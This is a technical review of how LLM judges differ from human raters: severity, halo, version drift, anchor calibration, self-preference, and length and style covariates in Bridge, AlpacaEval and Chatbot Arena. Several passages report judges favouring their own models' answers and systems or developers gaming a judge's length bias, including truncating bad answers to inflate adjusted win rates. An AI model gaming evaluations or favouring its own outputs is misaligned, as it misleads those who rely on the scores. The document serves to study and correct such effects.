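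A judge's severity on one task is a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but in English it was slightly stricter than Sonnet 4.6. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to strict (a Kendall correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on the better essays, so correcting every score by the same amount would favour weak writers over strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the judges were harsher on the weaker essays.

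Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes which judge looks best, by estimating each judge's severity on half of the essays, correcting its scores on the other half and ranking the judges again by their agreement with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference in kappa of only 0.029, and chance alone could produce a difference of 0.107. The test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.11. It also covered only rankings of judges, not rankings of the systems they score. A judge's constant severity largely cancels out when that judge scores every system, but not when different judges score different systems.

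### Repetition and halo

Repeating a judge's scoring makes the result steadier. Nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But repetition can't correct a judge's consistent errors, and Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance shows how large these are. A single score from a randomly chosen judge typically differs from the average that such judges would give the same essay by

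√(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877) ≈ 98 points.

The four terms are the judge's overall severity, its extra severity on that exam question, its reaction to that particular essay and random variation between runs. Repeating the judgement endlessly would remove only the random variation and leave 88 points. Accuracy was a problem in English too. On three of the four sets, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical difference between the two trained raters.

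Halo is a rater's tendency to let an overall impression influence separate scores, as when a rater gives a fluent essay extra credit for its evidence. In a Rasch analysis, it appears as a pattern in the errors that remain after the model accounts for quality, severity and difficulty, with the rater scoring some essays too high on every dimension and others too low.

Sunkavalli predicted that judges would show more halo than trained people. The planned comparison narrowly supported this, but it compared judges on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. A later check compared both on the same English essays, and no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The measure is also unstable. The same people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in an analysis of people alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 in one that included the judges. Whether judges show more halo than people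 therefore remains unresolved. Asking for each dimension in a separate call roughly halved the median halo in six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Differences that severity doesn't explain

Cong and colleagues tested whether judges and people find the same cases hard. They used 1,600 news summaries rated by eight people and 17 open-weight judges of up to 14 billion parameters, and fitted the Rasch model separately to each group's ratings. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. Using only the three expert raters and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters raised the rank correlation to 0.69.

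They then measured how far the ratings for each summary and dimension fell from the model's predictions, and called a case hard if this error was above the group's median. The errors of judges and people had a rank correlation of only 0.09, and restricting the groups to experts and larger judges made no difference. For consistency with the source, 75% of cases were hard for the judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Noise probably explains some of the weak correlation, since the expert figures rest on three ratings per case, but it is unlikely to explain why the judges had more hard cases on consistency and people had more on coherence.

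Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found in *Rating the Raters* that a judge's severity can vary by question. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered ten questions about hatefulness in social media comments. All nine gave higher hatefulness ratings overall than the median person. But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they generally gave lower ratings than their overall severity predicted. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what a single severity per model would predict.

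The models also used some of the answer scales inconsistently. On the violence question, the estimated thresholds were out of order, which means at least one middle answer was not the most likely at any level of hatefulness. Krippendorff's alpha among the models was still 0.76 on this question, so raters can agree well on a scale that doesn't work as intended.

### When a judge changes version

Updating a judge can change its severity. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

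| Change of judge | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so some of the changes may come from how the platform runs the models. Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, rising in two and falling in two. Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity without affecting agreement, which would make the updates hard to notice.

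Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided the hosting problem by using fixed copies of open-weight models to score machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, which its predecessor had not done. Although its final scores were no longer informative, it still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped to separate sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the model did not have this problem when it scored code reviews.

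An upgrade may not make a judge more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. Among the steps from one judge to the next, only the move from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 gave a robust gain in accuracy.

### The AI Security Institute's model

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate the quality of systems and the behaviour of judges together. They use the ordered logit model and build up the latent score from several parts:

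latent score = overall average + judge effect + system effect + judge-by-system effect

The judge effect is severity with the sign reversed, so a strict judge has a negative effect. The judge-by-system effect captures a judge's special treatment of one system. All the paper's examples use simulated data, as do those in the 2026 conference version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, according to its abstract. These examples show what the method can detect but provide no evidence about real judges.

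When there are many graders, the model can treat people and LLM judges as two groups. It assumes that graders vary around their group's average and estimates both averages, which shows whether LLM judges are stricter than people on average. A grader with only a few ratings gets an estimate closer to the group's average, so a few odd ratings don't make that grader look extreme. In the simulated example, people were more lenient on average, but the model with groups predicted the data about as well as a simpler one without them. Dubois and colleagues recommend the simpler model in such cases.

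The model also helps explain low agreement. In the legal example, the strict judge and the worker have a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 if we treat the ratings as equally spaced. The judge's ratings are consistently 4 points below the worker's, so adding 4 to each raises alpha to 1. Suppose a third judge rates the same summaries 7, 9, 5, 8 and 6. Its alpha with the worker is almost as low, at −0.17, but its differences from the worker look random and its average already matches the worker's, so no shift will help.

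Dubois and colleagues use simulated ratings to separate consistent differences in severity from other disagreement between graders. They generate ratings from the fitted model, subtract each grader's effect from the latent scores, generate ratings again, and compare alpha for the two sets. In their example, alpha rose from below zero to a much higher value after the subtraction, so consistent differences in severity had caused most of the disagreement. Repeating the simulation also shows how uncertain each alpha is.

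### Self-preference

The judge-by-system effect can reveal self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model. Suppose judge A and system A run on one model, and judge B and system B run on another. Judge A gives average latent scores of 2.0 to system A and 0.5 to system B, while judge B gives them 0.8 and 0.3. Both judges prefer system A, but judge A's gap is 1.5 and judge B's is 0.5. The difference of 1.0 could arise because judge A favours its own system, judge B favours its own, or both do. Human ratings of the same answers can help decide between these explanations.

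*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) used human ratings in this way on real data. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged one another's answers, and three people rated every answer. A regression predicted each judge's score from the average human score, with a separate slope and severity for each judge. It also included one bonus for the judge's own answers and another for answers from the same model family. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the self-preference bonus is 0.25. A judge then gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to another model's answer with a human score of 0.5, and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its own answer with the same human score.

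The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. Noise in the human scores could produce part of this pattern. If those scores understate the real differences in quality, a strong model that correctly rates its answers highly will seem to favour itself, and a weak model will seem too hard on itself. Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Noise in the human scores doesn't explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that also favoured itself.

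### Linking judges with an anchor set

In educational testing, an anchor is usually a question or test taker that appears in more than one version of a test, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains. For LLM judges, the anchors are a fixed set of outputs with human ratings. Each judge scores the anchors, and the analyst uses the differences between its scores and the human ratings to adjust the judge's other scores.

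Suppose people give three anchor essays 400, 600 and 800 points, and a judge gives them 300, 450 and 600. The judge is 150 points too low on average, so the simplest correction adds 150 to every score. But the judge's scores are also too close together. Multiplying them by 4/3 reproduces the human scores exactly. For a new essay that the judge scores at 600, the first method gives 750 and the second gives 800.

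Sunkavalli tested both methods on the Portuguese essays. Without correction, the judges' typical error averaged 191 points. Adding a constant reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100, and adjusting the spread as well reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of human scores reduced it only to 178, because it fitted the anchors too closely.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a constant correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The total share of wrong decisions therefore fell from 57% to 26%.

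Nova Lite's typical error was 216 points and its average shift was 148, so removing the shift completely would leave an error of √(216² − 148²) ≈ 157 points. This error remains because the gap between the judge's score and the human score varies from essay to essay. The estimate of the shift also has a standard error of about 157/√10 ≈ 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 points with 100.

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, learned a conversion from each judge label to a human label, usually from about 100 examples. On one medical safety task, the judges often chose "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". Converting the labels raised Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse from 6% to 80%. But on a related task of rating how risky a medical question was, three judges with agreement of 21% to 43% all reached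 about 85% after conversion. This could happen if the conversion gives nearly every item the most common human label, which improves agreement without making the judge more informative.

An anchor set can also show when a correction isn't enough. Zhang and Yang recommend calibrating the new judge if an update has only shifted its scores, scoring the old outputs again if their order has changed, and not using the new judge if its scores no longer distinguish between outputs. They suggest that about 200 judge calls on anchors are enough to tell which case applies. In their data, the best single conversion from old scores to new ones corrected the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in score changes between proposals. The anchors also need to resemble the outputs the judge will score. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, some of which the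 researchers had constructed, but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals, a difference that could be chance.

Comparing two versions of a judge on the same outputs doesn't require human ratings. In Sunkavalli's simulations, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four largest version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to monitor an AI product over time. When the product's average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. To tell which, Li regularly rescores a few human-rated anchors with the current judge. Changes in the product can't affect these scores, so a shift in them points to the judge. After a judge switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 test runs. After a change to a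 stricter judge prompt, it did so in 110 of 120. If the product and anchor scores both change at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge by design, so it can miss a real decline in the product that coincides with a judge update.

### When human raters disagree

Calibration puts a judge on the scale of the people who rated the anchors. If those people are 50 points stricter than another group, every judge calibrated to them will be too. The human scores for Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays come from practice websites that don't identify their raters, so it is unclear whose standard the corrected judges follow. The 219-point spread between the judges doesn't depend on that standard.

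Disagreement among human raters also makes it hard to tell how good a judge is. van den Burg and colleagues report that on four of six tasks, their corrected judges agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This is easier than it sounds. If three people rate an answer 3, 4 and 5, no two of them agree, but a judge that rates it 4 agrees with one of them.

A judge could therefore agree with a human rater more closely than two human raters agree with each other. If two raters are equally reliable and make independent errors, a judge whose scores matched true quality exactly would correlate with either of them at the square root of their correlation with each other. The two raters of Sunkavalli's English essays correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the set, so such a judge would reach 0.79 to 0.88. The best judges reached 0.51 to 0.69.

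People don't always disagree this much. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. When an LLM judge departs from ratings like these, noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the reason.

Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't settle disagreements about what the instructions mean. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* gives examples of such disagreements in rating toxicity, helpfulness and factual accuracy. If half the raters give an answer a 2 under one reading and the other half give it a 4 under another, the average is 3, a rating that neither reading supports. A judge's own uncertainty is a poor guide to where raters disagree. On HelpSteer2, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the spread of a judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the spread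 of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and not at all for complexity and verbosity. When the readings are known, an analyst can calibrate the judge to each group of raters separately and report both scores.

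## Measuring which properties of a text move a judge's score

Calibration can correct a judge's overall severity, but the gap between its scores and human scores still varies between outputs. Some of that variation may depend on measurable properties of the output, such as length or formatting. Bridge, a framework Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how much each property contributes to this gap.

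### The Bridge model

Bridge assumes that each output has a latent score representing human preferences, and that people's ratings follow from it through the ordered logit model. The judge has a latent score of its own:

judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ · covariates

The number β sets how strongly the judge's score responds to the human score. γ contains one coefficient for each covariate, and γ · covariates is the sum of the covariates weighted by those coefficients. If every coefficient in γ is 0 and β is positive, the judge and people rank outputs the same way and differ only in how they use the scale. If length has a negative coefficient, the judge scores the longer of two answers lower when people rate them equally.

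The model has separate cutpoints for people and the judge, so it also allows for one being more severe than the other. For pairwise judging, the levels are again loss, tie and win, and each covariate is the difference between the two answers in one property.

Nobody can observe either latent score, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the model in three steps:

1. They obtain the judge's probability for each possible rating. For GPT models they read the token probabilities. For open models they sample 50 verdicts, each with its own reasoning, and count them.
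2. They find the latent scores and cutpoints that come closest to reproducing those probabilities. All outputs share one set of cutpoints, and the first is set to 0 because the scale has no natural zero.
3. They rearrange the formula to give human latent score = (judge's latent score − γ · covariates) / β. Fitting an ordered logit model to the human ratings then gives β, γ and the human cutpoints.

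In the earlier ordered logit example, the second step would recover the latent score of 0.5 and the first cutpoint of −2 from the five rating probabilities. Shifting the scale up by 2 puts that cutpoint at 0 and the latent score at 2.5. With only two possible verdicts, the latent score is the log-odds, so an 80% chance of "yes" gives log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

### Calibration without covariates

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained for judging, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2. They took human judgements from BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. In BigGen Bench, people used detailed rubrics to rate four systems' answers to each of 695 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The Chatbot Arena data were votes on 5,000 pairs of answers.

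They first set every coefficient in γ to 0. On a five-level scale, this leaves only β and four human cutpoints to estimate, so a small sample of human labels is enough. On both datasets, calibrating with 20 to 320 human labels brought the judges' probabilities closer to the human judgements. Putting human-rated examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt instead helped only slightly.

Most of the gain came from calibration alone. Adding covariates improved the predicted probabilities somewhat further on both datasets, and improved accuracy mainly on Chatbot Arena. Covariates can also reorder the latent scores, which this kind of calibration can't do because it only divides them all by β, so covariates matter more for ranking than their small contribution to overall accuracy suggests. With Selene-1-Mini as the judge, they greatly changed the predicted preference for some pairs.

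### How the researchers built the covariates

Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 covariates, all measured from the answers and not from the prompts:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 | words, characters, average sentence length |
| Readability and vocabulary | 6 | Flesch reading ease, number of different words |
| Formatting and punctuation | 18 | bold words, headers, list items, question marks |
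| Sentiment | 4 | positive or negative tone, subjectivity |
| Linking words | 5 | "furthermore", "however", "therefore" |
| Qualities scored by a language model | 9 | creativity, clarity, conciseness |

Simple programs compute the first 38 covariates. For the other nine, GPT-4o-mini scores the answer from 0 to 5, and the covariate is the probability-weighted mean of its scores. These nine are therefore LLM judgements, and GPT-4o-mini is also one of the six judges under study. A coefficient for creativity applies to creativity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, which may not match what a voter finds creative. GPT-4o-mini also scores each answer without the prompt, so its scores can't account for whether the user wanted creativity.

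Many of the covariates overlap. An answer with more words nearly always has more characters, so a regression that includes both can't separate their effects. The researchers grouped correlated covariates and replaced each group with its first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the group's variation as possible. They reduced the number of groups until no two components had a correlation above 0.7. This left 31 covariates for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. "Text length", for example, combines the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words. Each component has a standard deviation of 1, so its coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

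If none of the 37 covariates mattered, about four would still pass a test at the 10% level by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, even when the tests are correlated. The correction is strict enough that, with 37 tests and a limit of 5%, a covariate would need a p-value below about 0.05 / (37 × 4.2) ≈ 0.0003 to pass on its own. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1 differed from people on seven covariates at the 10% level before the correction and on three after it.

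Covariates can also help predict when a judge is reliable. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for each of ten judges to predict whether its score would be close to a human expert's. The inputs included length, readability, counts of difficult words and embedding components, measured on both the source text and the output. For each new output, the method averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The paper reports that these averages agreed with people better than any single judge or fixed panel did. The method can improve agreement with people without showing whether a property raises or lowers a judge's score, which is what Bridge tries to estimate.

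### Length, creativity and bold text

On Chatbot Arena, three covariates separated all six judges from people. The table also includes GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers tested separately.

| Judge | Text length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.90 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
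| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

A negative coefficient means that people gave the property more weight than the judge did. People therefore gave more weight to length and creativity, and the judges gave more weight to bold text.

GPT-4.1's length coefficient of −0.54 illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose that β is 1, ties are impossible, and the judge's score implies an even human vote between two answers of the same length. If the second answer is one standard deviation longer and nothing else differs, its predicted human score rises to 0 − (−0.54 × 1) = 0.54, and the predicted share of people who prefer it is sigmoid(0.54) ≈ 63%.

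The result depends on β. If β were 2, the shift would be 0.27 and the share 57%. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that GPT-4.1-nano is four times as biased as GPT-4.1. With a β of 1, GPT-4.1-nano's coefficient would raise a 50% prediction to 89%, which seems implausible for a difference in length alone, so its β is probably well above 1. A fair comparison between judges uses γ/β, the shift in the predicted human score.

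The results on BigGen Bench only partly matched those on Chatbot Arena. Length again had a negative coefficient for every judge, from −0.39 to −0.83. People also valued positive sentiment more than all six judges did, and four judges valued code blocks more than people did. But the coefficients for creativity and bold text were close to zero and not significant, so those two differences may be specific to Chatbot Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that its users often come to play with the models.

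They also say that nobody had told the judges to value creativity. That is true of the GPT judges, but the Chatbot Arena prompt used for the three open models included instructions to consider creativity when needed and to value concise answers. The instruction about concise answers could explain part of those models' negative length coefficients. The prompt can't explain the whole pattern, because the GPT judges' prompt had neither instruction and their coefficients have the same signs.

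The researchers also split the Chatbot Arena prompts into technical and non-technical ones. After correction, no difference between judges and people was significant for technical prompts, which the researchers take as a sign that the two diverge mainly on subjective content. The coefficients don't support this for length, since GPT-4.1's was −0.60 on technical prompts and −0.55 on the others. The smaller sample, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, better explains the lost significance.

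### Checks on the method

Two experiments tested whether Bridge can detect a bias that researchers have added on purpose. Both used GPT-4o-mini's ordinary ratings in place of human ratings. In the first, the researchers subtracted a formatting covariate, such as the number of headers, from the judge's latent scores. The estimated coefficient for headers fell by exactly 1, from −0.36 to −1.36. Subtracting a covariate from one side of the formula must lower its coefficient by 1 whatever the data are, so the result confirms that the software works but provides little evidence about real biases.

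The second experiment was harder. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with a particular kind of formatting.

| Instruction to the judge | Coefficient for bold and italics | Coefficient for headers | Coefficient for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Penalise bold and italics | −1.99 | 0.47 | −1.58 |
| Penalise headers | −0.07 | −1.01 | −3.06 |
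| Penalise lists | −0.17 | −0.23 | −5.66 |

Each instruction lowered the coefficient for the feature it targeted, but telling the judge to penalise headers lowered the coefficient for lists even more. Either the judge treated lists as a similar kind of formatting, or the regression couldn't fully separate features that often appear together. An analyst who saw only the third row would conclude that the judge mainly disliked lists.

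The findings also depend on the amount of data. When the researchers repeated the Chatbot Arena analysis on half of the sample, without correcting for multiple tests, they recovered 46% of the differences that were significant in the full data. Of the differences that were significant in the half-sample, 61% were also significant in the full data. On BigGen Bench, these figures were 60% and 90%. The strongest effects, such as length, are therefore more trustworthy than the many small ones.

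### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Researchers had already used regression to adjust for length before Bridge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, and a system's score is its win rate against that baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the system's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's preferences:

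P(system wins) = sigmoid(system effect + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction effect)

The system effect is the difference in strength between the system and the baseline. The instruction effect accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so each extra stretch of text counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters, and the researchers estimate it separately for each system. After fitting the model, they remove the length term and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

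Suppose a system has an effect of −0.3, φ is 0.8, the instruction effect is 0 and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61, and the system beats the baseline sigmoid(0.31) ≈ 58% of the time. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to sigmoid(−0.3) ≈ 43%, which puts it behind the baseline.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Systems with short answers moved up the leaderboard, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell eight places. Across 38 systems, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though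 the increase was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

Adjusting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut bad answers down to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still far too high.

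*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from each system. If a system's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no examples of how it performs at equal length, and the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The paper suggests asking such systems for some shorter answers.

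Xu, Ruis and colleagues still used the length adjustment in their 2025 work on cyclic preferences. But its judge dates from 2023, and the correlation of 0.98 comes from systems available in early 2024, so that correlation may not hold for current systems.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression on human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that then ran the site, adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

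P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B + γ · style differences)

The first version used four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, LMSYS computes (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value), then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap produces a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

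Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When two systems are equally strong, one extra unit of normalised length therefore raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. These coefficients come from human votes, so they measure people's preference for longer answers, not an LLM judge's.

Even a modest effect per vote can change the rankings on a leaderboard when scores are close. With all four features in the model, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

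In 2025, Arena's *sentiment control* (the site has since shortened its name to Arena) added the number of emojis and a language model's classification of each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. A single coefficient for positivity would miss this second effect. Under the new adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

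Style control has remained in use. In 2026, a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the public style-controlled data, and an employee added it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also describes a style adjustment for the company's own leaderboard of human votes.

Arena has changed its covariates as the site has changed. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a covariate for each effect. A list of covariates that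 suits one way of collecting votes may therefore be incomplete for another.

### Do judges favour long answers?

Bridge's negative length coefficients seem to contradict the usual claim that LLM judges favour long answers. The choice of judge doesn't explain this, because GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, also had negative length coefficients in Bridge (−0.90 on Chatbot Arena and −0.49 on BigGen Bench).

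Part of the conflict comes from different standards of comparison. Bridge measures a judge's response to length relative to people's, while AlpacaEval's adjustment treats any response to length as an error. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.3 to the judge's latent score and 0.6 to the human one, with β equal to 1. If two answers are otherwise equal, the judge picks the longer one 57% of the time and people pick it 65% of the time. The judge favours long answers, but its Bridge coefficient is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 because it favours them less than people do.

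If an analyst then removes the effect of length from the judge's preferences, the judge picks the longer answer 50% of the time, and the gap between the judge and people grows from 8 percentage points to 15. Maia Polo and colleagues warn about this outcome when the aim is to match human preferences.

Matching human preferences isn't always the aim. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't correct for length because people showed a similar bias in the data they had analysed. They began correcting for it after systems on the leaderboard started to exploit the judge's bias in ways that the developers thought probably wouldn't have worked on people. Other studies test judges against standards that don't depend on human votes. *Style Outweighs Substance*, for example, reports that judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Whether a judge is wrong to respond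 to length depends on why the answer is longer, which neither regression can determine.

### Single answers and whole systems

It is unclear why removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval scores raised their correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. If people value length even more than judges do, the correlation should have fallen.

Maia Polo and colleagues attribute this to the level of analysis. Bridge compares human and LLM judgements of the same answers, while the AlpacaEval result compares how the judge and people rank 38 systems, using different prompts and answers for each. Length can have opposite effects at these two levels, because a longer answer from a given system may cover more of the question, while a system that generally writes longer answers may just be padding them.

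Suppose length is measured in standard deviations, and answers average 0 for system P and 2 for system Q. People value P's answers at 0.5 on average and Q's at 0. Within each system, each extra unit of length adds 1 to the human score because it reflects useful content. The judge can't distinguish content from padding, so it starts from the same 0.5 for P and 0 for Q but adds 0.5 for every unit of length in either system.

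| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge's average score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge's average score without length | 0.5 | 0 |
| Human reward for one extra unit within the system | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge's reward for one extra unit within the system | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The judge ranks Q first, contrary to the human ranking, and removing the effect of length from its scores corrects this. Yet within each system, the judge rewards length only half as much as people do. An analysis of individual answers would therefore tend to find that the judge favors brevity relative to people if most variation in length were within systems.

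Maia Polo and colleagues argue that comparing single answers is the more direct and reliable way to study the bias. They are right if the question is how a judge and people react to the same text. But analysing single answers doesn't settle whether systems with longer answers rank too high on a leaderboard, which is what matters there.

### How random error could imitate a preference for brevity

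Bridge's model has no term for a judge's random or idiosyncratic errors. Such errors can produce a negative length coefficient even when the judge treats length exactly as people do, which weakens Bridge's result on length and could affect the whole argument.

Suppose one unit of length adds 0.5 to both the human score and the judge's score. The judge's score also contains random error, with the same variance as the part of human preferences that has nothing to do with length. Half of the unexplained variation in the judge's score is then noise, so the best prediction of the human score gives the judge's score a weight of only one half. That also halves the credit for length already in the judge's score, and the regression restores the missing half through the length covariate:

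predicted human score = 0.5 × judge's latent score + 0.25 × length

In Bridge's notation, 1/β = 0.5 and −γ/β = 0.25, so β = 2 and γ = −0.5. This γ is close to GPT-4.1's −0.54, but here the judge has no bias relative to people. Maia Polo and colleagues' robustness test doesn't rule this out, because it added a curved effect of the covariates to the judge's score but no random error.

Some of the results fit the noise explanation. Coefficients caused by noise would shrink toward zero as judges improve, and GPT-4.1, probably the strongest judge, has the smallest coefficients on Chatbot Arena. Noise would also give every judge a similar pattern of coefficients, because all the regressions use the same human votes. In the Chatbot Arena table, the creativity coefficient is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the length coefficient for all seven judges. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the similarity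 between judges as a sign of shared biases from similar training, which is also possible. Regressing each judge's latent score directly on length would help separate the two explanations, because random error in the score doesn't bias that slope.

The finding about bold text is harder to explain by noise. If people like a property, noise pushes its coefficient below zero, as it does for length. Human voters slightly favoured bold text in LMSYS's regression, but the Bridge coefficient for bold text on Chatbot Arena is positive for every judge. The judges' stronger preference for bold text than humans' on that site is therefore more likely to be real than their apparent preference for brevity.

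## When a covariate is a bias and when it is part of quality

A regression can show that a judge gives longer answers higher scores, but the coefficient alone can't show that the judge is biased. Suppose someone asks what to check before buying a used car. Answer C names three useful checks in 60 words, and answer D names six in 120 words. The judge gives one point per useful check, so C scores 3 and D scores 6. If all answers use about 20 words per check, a regression of score on length gives a coefficient of about 0.05 points per word, although the judge never counts words. An analyst who removes the effect of length gives C and D the same score, even though D names twice as many useful checks.

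A different judge might ignore the checks and give 0.05 points per word. It would also score C at 3 and D at 6, so scores on these two answers don't distinguish the judges. Answer E would, because it has three checks in 120 words, so the judge that counts checks gives it 3 and the judge that counts words gives it 6.

### How a property can relate to quality

A property can affect only the judge, be part of quality, or merely correlate with it. Changing only that property and observing what happens can distinguish these cases.

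| Property | Does the change affect quality? | Does it affect the judge's score? | Result of controlling for the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, for a judge that counts words | no | yes | removes a bias |
| Useful checks, for a judge that counts checks | yes | yes | removes real quality |
| Length, for a judge that counts checks | no | no | removes real quality, unless the regression also includes the number of checks |

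The same property can be a bias for one request and part of quality for another. If a car buyer wants a list short enough to read at the dealership, brevity is part of quality, and a judge is right to mark down extra words.

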